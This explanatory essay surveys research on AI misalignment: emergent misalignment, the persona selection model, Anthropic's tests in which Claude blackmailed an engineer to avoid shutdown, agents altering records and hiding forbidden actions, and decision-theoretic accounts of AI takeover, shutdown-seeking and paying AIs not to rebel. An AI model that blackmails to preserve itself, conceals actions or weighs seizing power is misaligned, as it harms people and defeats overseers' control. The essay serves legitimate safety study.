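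The evidence for malice in language models is mixed. Fine-tuned models did worse on Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures how often a model violates ethical norms when making decisions in social situations, so their hostility affects choices as well as opinions. But their answers depended heavily on format. Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as a Python program, and an agent that wanted to hurt people would have no obvious reason to care about the format.

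The eight main questions each call for a single answer, so they reveal little about whether a model's hostility persists. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and the model has a 20% chance of being hostile at each one. If the chances are independent, it will carry out the whole plan about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). If it instead turns hostile at the start of 20% of conversations and stays hostile, it will attempt the whole plan in one conversation out of five. Both models would get the same score on the eight questions, but only the second would be much of a danger.

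### Choosing among learned characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, propose an explanation of emergent misalignment that does not require the model to acquire a new goal. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict a novel or an online argument, it has to represent what the people in it believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers reward helpful answers, which makes the model simulate one particular character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

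According to this account, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the idea, the model updates its view of the Assistant as a detective updates a list of suspects:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose the Assistant is almost certainly honest and competent, but could be careless or malicious. Suppose the honest character would put a security flaw in ordinary code 1% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 90%. The table shows how a few examples of insecure code would change the probability of each character.

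| Character | Before training | After 1 example | After 3 examples | After 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 98% | 60% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 35% | 41% | 7% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 5% | 59% | 93% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, so their probabilities would hardly have changed. This explains why the same code was harmless in the control experiment. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully.

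By the same calculation, the malicious character should have taken over completely after 6,000 examples if the strict version were correct, but GPT-4o was hostile in only about 20% of its answers. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

Evidence from inside the models supports a looser version of this claim. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they called the "toxic persona", that grew stronger with emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so fine-tuning seems to have reactivated something the model had already learned.

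In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues list the five patterns with the strongest influence: the toxic persona, sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction and descriptions of "what not to do". People who write this kind of text are usually joking, and few want anyone to follow the advice. Much of what sounds like malice may therefore be closer to parody, although a user who took the advice would still come to harm.

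The Assistant is an AI, so the model also draws on what it has read about AIs. Marks and colleagues describe many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, as bad role models. In one demonstration, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-finished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. The model was continuing a familiar kind of story from the opening they gave it. The paperclip maximizer is indifferent to people, so a model can learn indifferent characters from stories as well as cruel ones.

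Marks and colleagues warn that if a model represents the Assistant as a humanlike being whom people have mistreated, it may also represent the Assistant as resentful, which could lead the model to sabotage its developers. Such a model would have a motive like AM's without having suffered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that an AI's behaviour can be destructive without being power-seeking. On the persona account, a capable AI that simulated a vengeful character could do great damage without first working out that resources would be useful, and it might want only the resources its revenge required. The arguments for instrumental convergence would not predict this behaviour, because they start from an agent that calculates what would best serve a goal.

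Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the language model has no aims of its own and works like an operating system on which characters run. At the other, it is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could stop. They think there may also be something in between, such as a simple mechanism that switches between characters to increase something like user engagement.

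One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the view that only the Assistant has preferences. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give Claude a pleasant probability puzzle, and if it lands tails, the user will ask for help poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model gave each result about half the time. Post-training had therefore shifted the model's predictions about the world outside the Assistant toward results the Assistant would have liked.

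### Blackmail and better stories

If models imitate the AIs they have read about, developers might improve them by training them on better stories. Anthropic tested this after finding that models from many developers sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, an AI learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers.

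The model used blackmail to keep serving its assigned goal, not out of malice in the sense of wanting harm for its own sake, so it resembles HAL much more than AM. In one transcript, it wrote that being shut down would end its ability to serve that goal, and that threatening to reveal the affair was the most effective way to prevent this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the full technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the behaviour. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model did not act on its own. When Claude faced something unfamiliar, it treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. The researchers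 think it most likely learned these expectations from science fiction.

The press reported this last claim in articles such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The evidence for it is indirect. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that the model relies on a general idea of how AIs behave when it does not recognize its own character. But that idea could also come from news reports or from research papers on AI risk, which describe scheming machines at length.

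Kutasov and colleagues then had a model write stories about AIs that behave well, following the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was designed to resemble the tests. Training a base model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced its misbehaviour after some ordinary chat training. A later set of about 12,000 stories emphasized psychological health, with characters who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to other documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best large mixture of stories and documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

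Good stories can help even if bad ones did not cause the problem, just as aspirin can cure a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure why the stories work. The emphasis on psychological health may matter, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

Their other experiments suggest that a model benefits from reading the reasons for good behaviour. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

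| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |

Kutasov and colleagues matched the best results from training on such dilemmas with a much smaller set of conversations in which users, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and the AI gave them thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. Because these conversations were so unlike the tests, the improvement is better evidence that the model's general behaviour changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

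### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct way to measure the influence of stories is to train otherwise similar models on different descriptions of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with small models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed, including material on fictional villains such as HAL. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

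They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Some scenarios came from articles, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so these tested whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

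| What the model read about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples clearly made a large difference. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points in one set of scenarios and had no effect in the other. A model choosing at random would also score 50%, so the model trained on text about bad AIs did not, on average, favour the bad action. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed news and research along with fiction, so the result does not show which was responsible.

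After post-training, when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about bad AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that was clearly described in a model's training data. Bad examples had a lasting effect only in some of their other experiments, in which they added the documents late in training. The claim that descriptions of malign AI make assistants more malign, for which Marks and colleagues cite the study, is therefore only partly right.

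Tice and colleagues also inserted friendly AIs into thousands of classic stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much worse than their factual-sounding documents. Much of a story's text is scenery and plot, and a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a decision about its successor. Anthropic's stories may have succeeded because they explained their characters' reasoning, or because the models were more capable. The two studies also used different tests, so it is hard to tell why the results differed.

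Neither study measures malice directly. The bad choices in Tice and colleagues' scenarios include avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, which would serve many goals. A personality test they used comes closer. One question is about whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback, and the possible answers include hacking and spreading rumours. The model trained on text about good AIs scored lower on psychopathy than the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the lowest scores on such traits belonged to a model trained on text about bad AIs and almost nothing else about AI. Training on text about good AIs also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

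### How far the results carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that findings like these are weak evidence about superintelligence, because they think training would give a much more capable AI preferences that nobody chose and that its early behaviour does not reveal. If so, a model's hostile remarks are no more informative than its friendly ones. This is a strong objection to expecting a cruel superintelligence because GPT-4o praised murder after training on a few thousand examples of bad code, and it applies equally to expecting a kind one because Claude has stopped blackmailing engineers.

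The argument that a superintelligence is unlikely to be malicious is weaker if developers build it by continuing to train a language model. It would start with a large stock of human and fictional characters, and early training might influence which of them shaped its later goals. Marks and colleagues think that much heavier post-training could give models aims that do not belong to any character. But they did not notice their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

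It is also unclear how well the improvements generalise. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the original test, but admits that its audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions in other situations. In Anthropic's follow-up using simulated workplaces, agents altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have shown unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

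Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from what they write, such as the blackmailer's explanation that it wanted to avoid being shut down. A model with a malign goal would have good reason not to write about it, so researchers increasingly need to examine a model's internal activity as well as its words.

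## Goals that limit themselves, and why some of them would not stay limited

An AI that bears people no ill will could still take everything they need, so its appetite for resources matters as much as its attitude to people. Some terminal goals are non-expansionist, meaning that an agent serves them best without acquiring ever more resources. There are four main kinds:

- The agent wants a fixed amount of something, such as a million paperclips.
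- It cares only about a certain place or period, such as the state of one island until the end of the year.
- It has a terminal dislike of using resources, so every joule it spends counts against the result.
- It wants to stop existing.

A goal can combine several of these limits. A robot whose goal is one tidy flower bed by Friday, using as little water as possible, has the first three.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, self-limiting goals are just as possible as expansionist ones. A superintelligence might love unspoiled nature, want to stay in one part of the solar system, or prefer thrift, and any of these could give it a reason not to colonize space. Developers might even choose such a goal, since restraint is an obvious thing to want in a powerful machine. Nobody knows how likely they are to try or to succeed.

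A limited goal can still be very large, and it protects people only if the AI can reach it without taking what they need. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that would be content with one solar system or one galaxy. It might see people as competitors for that territory, or fear that they would build a rival superintelligence. Even without those worries, it would start work on Earth, and the simplest way to reach other stars might be to use up the Earth's resources first.

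### Checking without end

An agent with a small goal might also expand because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom illustrated this problem of over-verification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the chapter, gives a version with ten. Once the agent seems to have made all ten, it always gains more by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping.

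Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it has made at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has finished the job and is 99.9999% sure of this, so its expected utility is 0.999999. It might have miscounted or have a false memory of making them. A recount is useful because the agent can make more if it finds a shortage. Suppose each recount would reveal nine tenths of any remaining errors, and the agent corrects those it finds.

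| Recounts so far | Chance of an undetected shortage | Gain in expected utility from another recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000009 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 0.000000009 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.0000000009 |

The gains from further checks shrink quickly but never reach zero. The agent has no other use for its time, so if it loses nothing by checking, it will go on checking forever, and it will build more computers and better instruments if they make its checks more reliable.

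Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour entrenchment and trace it to three assumptions: the agent maximizes expected utility, never assigns zero probability to any possible event, and gets utility only from reaching its goal. They add that the agent might make extra paperclips as insurance. An agent whose goal was exactly a million paperclips would have no reason to make spares, because they would put the total over a million, but it could still keep recounting them.

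Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives a more general condition. If an agent can always find a slightly better prospect that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule), it will use up all the energy in the universe. For example, an AI that wants at least one pink car might turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars, because each extra car makes it slightly more likely that at least one is really pink.

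Besides checking that its goal has been met, an AI could use spare resources to keep it that way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants one particular car to be red. Even if it were certain the car was red now, it could build defences to stop anyone from painting it blue. If the car has to stay red forever, the AI also has to prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

People rarely check things forever, partly because they have other things to do. Someone who spent all day making sure the front door was locked would never get to work. An AI with several goals might stop checking for the same reason, but only if another goal required the time or materials, or would be harder to achieve if the AI took over the planet. An AI that wanted a million paperclips and a million staples might keep checking that it had enough of both.

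Existing AI systems do not behave like this. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a discussion from February 2026, Young says the prediction "isn't empirically grounded, so far." Developers train models to be helpful, which has no obvious finishing point, yet the models stop without difficulty. This is good evidence that training can produce systems that stop, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence that maximizes expected utility, because a model can learn where answers usually end without comparing the value of stopping and continuing. Young also accepts that a goal such as maximizing user engagement has no natural stopping point.

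### Deadlines, repeating targets and small costs

A goal can easily seem limited when it isn't, as in Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible. The agent has no time to gather resources on the way, but after the delivery it is no longer in a hurry and could turn the Earth into computers to make sure the milk arrived. If it discovered a mistake, it could still deliver the milk late, which by its standards is better than never.

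A deadline removes this motive. If the agent wants to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing it does after that can change whether it succeeded. Every gain in the table would then be zero. Goldstein and Robinson agree that goals with a deadline may be especially resistant to entrenchment, but warn that an agent might be unsure what time it is. If it thinks its clock might be fast, it still has some reason to continue. A deadline also doesn't restrain the agent before time runs out. An agent with a year to make a million paperclips might finish in a week and spend the other 51 weeks checking that it had made enough.

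A repeating target can help in a different way. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly ten million paperclips every year for the next 100 years and gets 1 point for each year in which it succeeds. Its chance of miscounting is one in a billion each year. If it took over the world to eliminate miscounts, it would gain

100 × 0.000000001 = 0.0000001 points

But people might resist. If there were one chance in a thousand that they would shut the agent down for good, the attempt would lose it

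0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points

The expected loss is a million times the gain, so the agent leaves the world alone. Even without human resistance, digging up the planet might cause a geological disaster that interrupts the next year's production.

This restraint depends on the agent's weakness. If the chance of being shut down were only one in ten billion, the expected loss would be a tenth of the gain, and the agent would go ahead unless something else deterred it. A repeating target also gives an agent a reason to survive, since an agent switched off next month would lose nearly a century of points.

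The remaining remedy is a small cost on resources. Suppose each recount lowers the agent's utility by 0.00000001. The first two recounts in the table are worth more than this and the third is worth slightly less, so the agent stops after two. With a cost for every joule, we can also work out the most energy it would ever spend on checking. It can gain at most 10⁻⁶, the probability that it has failed, so if each joule costs *c*, it will never spend more than

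10⁻⁶ / *c* joules

If *c* is 10⁻¹², this limit is a million joules, about the energy in two tablespoons of petrol. If *c* is 10⁻⁴⁰, it is 10³⁴ joules, which the Sun takes about ten months to produce. A penalty on resource use works only if it is large enough to matter and the agent cannot avoid it by having another machine do the checking.

### Agents that settle for good enough

Developers could also change how an agent chooses without changing its goal. A satisficer accepts any option it judges good enough rather than looking for the best. Arbital describes a simple version for a task like painting a car, where the agent may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It could paint one car and stop, but the rule also allows a plan to turn the galaxy into pink cars, because that plan scores above 0.95 too.

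Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that such an agent might not even remain a satisficer. The satisficer he has in mind values every paperclip equally and is content once the expected number reaches a target. If the target is nine, it is content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Suppose it has not yet reached its target and can rewrite its own code. A maximizer with the same utility function would never make a worse choice by that function's standards, so

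E(*U* if the agent is a maximizer) ≥ E(*U* if the agent is a satisficer)

where E(*U*) is expected utility. If the satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target, it may find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer do the work.

In one commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips who is about to appear on a game show. The host will toss a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and so expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximizer before the toss. Armstrong added that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance, instead of one move at a time, would already behave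 like a maximizer.

Other commenters objected to Armstrong's definition. His satisficer would be content with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Someone who is easily satisfied would normally prefer nine guaranteed paperclips. We could describe this preference with a utility function that rises up to nine paperclips and then stays level. An agent with this function would reject the gamble. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself before the game show, because a tenth paperclip would add no utility.

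Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was only about words. But the two definitions lead to different dangers. Armstrong's satisficer might turn into an agent that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. The bounded maximizer aims for only nine but might keep recounting them forever.

Some commenters also pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. But it has no reason to avoid changing, either. Suppose it can get all the paperclips it needs by pressing a button. It could press the button and stop, or turn itself into a maximizer before pressing it. Both plans meet the target, and the definition of a satisficer does not determine which it will choose.

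Choosing at random would not solve this. Turner and Tadepalli found that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power, even some that are far from optimal. The earlier example shows why. The AI can switch itself off, or stay on and then settle in state A, B or C, and these four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Suppose a satisficer accepts any state worth at least 3 and picks at random between the two that qualify. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, it switches itself off a quarter of the time, exactly as often as a maximizer would. If it instead considered switching off first and took the first acceptable option, it would switch itself off half the time.

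Armstrong later concluded that some agents that do not maximize have no reason to become maximizers. For example, an agent might want the expected number of paperclips to be as close as possible to nine. A maximizer would make far too many, so becoming one would defeat the agent's purpose. The agent also doesn't need to keep checking the count, because a 90% chance of ten paperclips and a 10% chance of none meets its target exactly.

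*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops designs of this type. The agent tries to bring the expected values of several measures into chosen ranges, without combining them into a single score. For example, a cleaning robot might aim to clean 80–90% of a floor using one or two units of electricity. If several plans would meet the target, the agent uses safety and performance criteria to choose among them. These criteria guide the choice that the target leaves open, but if the safety criteria are poor, the agent could still pick a dangerous plan that meets the target.

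The paper also describes quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of some ordinary set of actions. Suppose the set contains 1,000 plans, and the one with the highest score would be a catastrophe. A maximizer would always choose that plan. A quantilizer that picked from the top 10% would choose it about one time in a hundred, though it would usually do its job less well than a maximizer whose highest-scoring plan was safe.

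### Handing the work to a harder worker

A satisficer that never changed itself could still build a maximizer. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a very lazy person, who might be dangerous if they found an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do everything for them. One of Armstrong's commenters had already made much the same point, adding that the "minion" might keep collecting resources after its maker was satisfied.

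The danger depends on what the lazy agent dislikes. If it minds only its own effort, building a hard-working servant and delegating everything to it is an ideal solution. But if it minds all the energy that anyone uses as a result of its choices, it has a strong reason not to build one.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that an agent might also hesitate to build a new AI because it would face the same problem as human developers. Its creation could learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an unwelcome way. An agent with something to lose would therefore want any AI it builds to be safe. This is less reassuring if the agent is a satisficer that does not care what happens after it reaches its target.

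In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they doubt that restraint would last. They expect that penalizing an AI for working harder than a problem required would produce a superficial habit, which would disappear as the AI reflected on itself and became capable of something like curing cancer. They think a mind that simply pushes towards an outcome has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, but not too hard, and never builds anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from earlier research, not as a proof. Mathematicians can describe a more restrained design, such as an agent that aims for a range, but this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it or that it would survive in a superintelligence.

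They also question how modest people really are. When someone says they have no great ambitions, they ask whether that person would accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. Many people who live quietly might. If so, these people hold back mostly because changing the world is hard, and a superintelligence would find it much easier.

### Restraint for oneself and restraint for everyone

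An agent that dislikes expansion might think "I should not expand" or "no one should expand". These aims could lead to opposite behaviour. Philosophers call the first agent-relative, because it refers to the agent's own conduct, and the second agent-neutral.

Suppose one superintelligence wants to minimize its own energy use, and another wants to minimize everyone's. A young civilization nearby will use 10³⁰ joules over its history unless somebody stops it, and stopping it would take 10²⁰ joules.

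| What the agent dislikes | Score if it does nothing | Score if it stops the civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Its own use of energy | 0 | −10²⁰ |
| Anyone's use of energy | −10³⁰ | −10²⁰ |

The first agent stays at home, but the second attacks. Like the agent that wants to end all life, it would have to search and guard every galaxy it could reach, though it would leave almost all the matter untouched. It could be as dangerous as the paperclip maximizer to people who wanted to use some of that matter.

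A love of unspoiled nature may or may not limit what an agent does. An agent that only wants to avoid damaging nature through its own actions can do so by building nothing. But if it wants nature to remain unspoiled everywhere, it has a reason to stop others from farming and mining, perhaps starting with people on Earth.

Personal restraint has a loophole, because the agent has to decide what counts as itself. Suppose it wants a million paperclips but refuses to leave its island. If it doesn't regard a copy or a successor as part of itself, it could build one and send it to the mainland. Developers could close this loophole by making the agent responsible for everything it sets in motion but not for what others do independently, but they would then have to define "independently". If the agent sells someone a rocket engine, for example, it is unclear whether it is responsible for the buyer's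 expansion.

### Agents that want to be switched off

An agent that wants only to stop existing seems to have the least use for resources. Gallow mentions such an agent that can kill itself immediately. It has no reason to seek its own survival, so it is a clear exception to instrumental convergence.

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs like this on purpose. Developers would put shutdown out of an AI's reach and offer it as a reward for useful work. For example, they could lock the off button in a safe with a cryptographic code and open the safe once the AI had finished its tasks. If the AI secretly learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire that stopped the AI as soon as it acquired a dangerous ability. Developers could set a similar tripwire for an AI that was not supposed to go online by publishing the shutdown instructions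 on a website.

Such an AI would be much less prone to over-verification, because after a successful shutdown it would no longer be running to check the result. It also couldn't wrongly believe that it had succeeded since, as Descartes observed, anyone who is thinking can be sure that they exist. The AI might still worry beforehand that its attempt would fail and that people would prevent it from trying again, so it might want to overpower them first. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might defeat it, so trying to shut itself down directly is safer. People who noticed the plan could also let the AI switch itself off.

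Small errors in a shutdown goal could stop it from limiting itself. An AI that wanted a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while off, especially if it had other goals to return to. One that learned to value pressing the shutdown button, rather than shutting down, would have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. One that wanted to shut down as many times as possible would need somebody to keep restarting it.

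For an AI that wants to stop existing, the most dangerous error would be about what counts as itself. If it regarded every copy of itself, or every similar system, as part of itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of them were gone.

A more ordinary problem is that people switch off machines that misbehave, so an AI that wanted to be switched off could have a reason to cause trouble, as the computer Multivac does in an Isaac Asimov story. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures instead. They suggest a "slow shutdown", in which people reduce the AI's computing power until it is almost off and the AI cannot hurry the process. If the AI has a 90% chance of shutdown when it does its work and a 99% chance when it frightens people, it will frighten them. If a slow shutdown reduces the second figure to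 50%, it will do its work.

Even if this failed, people would have switched off the misbehaving AI and could improve the next version. That is a good answer if the AI can do nothing worse than draw unpleasant pictures. But a more capable AI could choose a threat so serious that nobody would dare delay, such as an attack on a large city's power supply. It might even prefer a large attack to a small one, because that would make shutdown more certain. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to design a suitable environment for a superintelligence, though they doubt that anyone could easily prove this.

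A shutdown-seeking AI that could reach its own off switch would press it, harming nobody but doing no work. Goldstein and Robinson therefore suggest using such AIs mainly during development, when people could test their methods with less danger, and giving the finished AI a different goal. The new goal would remove the incentive to misbehave in order to be switched off, but it would also remove the tripwire.

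An AI that did not care whether people switched it off would have no reason to resist or provoke a shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest such an AI is hard to design. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button or to make them press it, even when the agents must give something up to do so. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short life in which people press the button and a long one in which they do not. Under the theorems' conditions, even a slight improvement to either life will make the agent prefer that one.

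Some researchers have tried adjusting the agent's utility function so that it is always indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be much harder to train an AI to have such a precisely balanced goal than to reward it for shutting down. They concede that an AI trained their way might resist any attempt to give it a new goal, because a new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

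## Diminishing returns and the decision to seize power

An agent can be content with a modest share of the world even if its goal has no limit. A million dollars would change most people's lives, but a second million would matter less, and a hundredth hardly at all. Preferences are resource-satiable if a modest amount of resources nearly fulfils them. Unlike an agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips, an agent with such preferences always wants more, but it soon cares very little about getting it. Bostrom contrasted satiable and insatiable values in a 2025 interview. The paperclip maximizer's values are insatiable, because a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first.

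The difference matters most when an AI is deciding whether to risk a rebellion. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI's aggression depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of conflict. An AI that is unsure it could defeat humanity has less reason to fight than a very powerful one.

### The price of cooperation

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, the philosophers Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers apply this idea by training AIs to be risk-averse. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. It could have any terminal goal and value money only as a means to it.

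A misaligned AI may have little to lose by rebelling, since developers would modify it or shut it down if it pursued its real goal openly. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting. An AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its future pay.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, the attempt is worth as much to it as a guaranteed half of the universe, so it would prefer a deal only if offered more than half. People could hardly give up that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe such an offer.

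Thornley and MacAskill recommend a different utility function:

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*ax*)

Here *x* is the AI's wealth in dollars, e is about 2.718, and *a* measures how strongly the AI dislikes risk. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. If *a* is 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has a utility of 0.993, and the whole universe has a utility of almost exactly 1. The even chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316 and the certain $40 has a utility of 0.330, so the AI takes the $40. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate that such an agent would value the gamble at about $38.

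If the prize for a successful rebellion is vast, its utility is almost 1, so a rebellion with a probability *p* of success has an expected utility of about *p*. An AI that is certain to receive a payment of *x* will prefer it to rebellion if

1 − e^(−*ax*) > *p*, or *x* > −ln(1 − *p*)/*a*

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Price if utility is proportional to resources | Price with 1 − e^(−*ax*) | The same price if *a* is 0.01 |
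|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth of everything | 0.11/*a* | $11 |
| 50% | Half of everything | 0.69/*a* | $69 |
| 90% | Nine tenths of everything | 2.3/*a* | $230 |
| 99.9% | Nearly everything | 6.9/*a* | $691 |

Diminishing returns alone would not make an AI this cheap. If its utility were the square root of its resources, a 50% chance of the universe would be worth a guaranteed quarter of it. If its utility were the logarithm of its wealth and the universe were worth 10⁴⁰ dollars, the price would be about 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the world's annual economic output. The recommended function keeps the price low because it has an upper limit that a small payment nearly reaches.

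The AI may also doubt that people will pay. If it thinks they will keep their promise with probability *q*, the price becomes

*x* = (1/*a*) × ln(*q*/(*q* − *p*))

When *q* is 51% and *p* is 50%, this comes to about $394. A wage of roughly 10 cents a day would be worth that much to an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year. But if *q* is no higher than *p*, no payment is large enough.

Developers would not have to hit an exact level of risk aversion. With an *a* of 0.000001, the price in the same example would be about $3.9 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for the work of a superintelligence. But an AI that is too risk-averse may prefer a small, nearly certain gain from stealing to a larger, less certain reward for cooperating. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. It will cooperate if *a*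 is 0.01 but steal if *a* is 0.1.

An AI with this utility function takes the same risks however rich it is, because existing wealth reduces the value of an extra payment and the value of the universe by the same factor. For the same reason, pay that the AI would lose after a failed rebellion deters it, but money it would keep does not.

Payment could also discourage an AI from deliberately doing poor work. Thornley and MacAskill consider a safety task that would reduce an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would want almost 2% of the universe to do the task properly, while their example AI would want $1.99. If people cannot yet judge the work, they could promise to pay later. At the same discount rate, $394 now is equivalent to about $633 in five years.

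### Teaching an AI to prefer a small, safe payment

Developers could describe AIs as risk-averse in training documents, or reward risk-averse answers to questions about imaginary gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest real gambles, in which an AI chooses between $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10, then spends what it gets.

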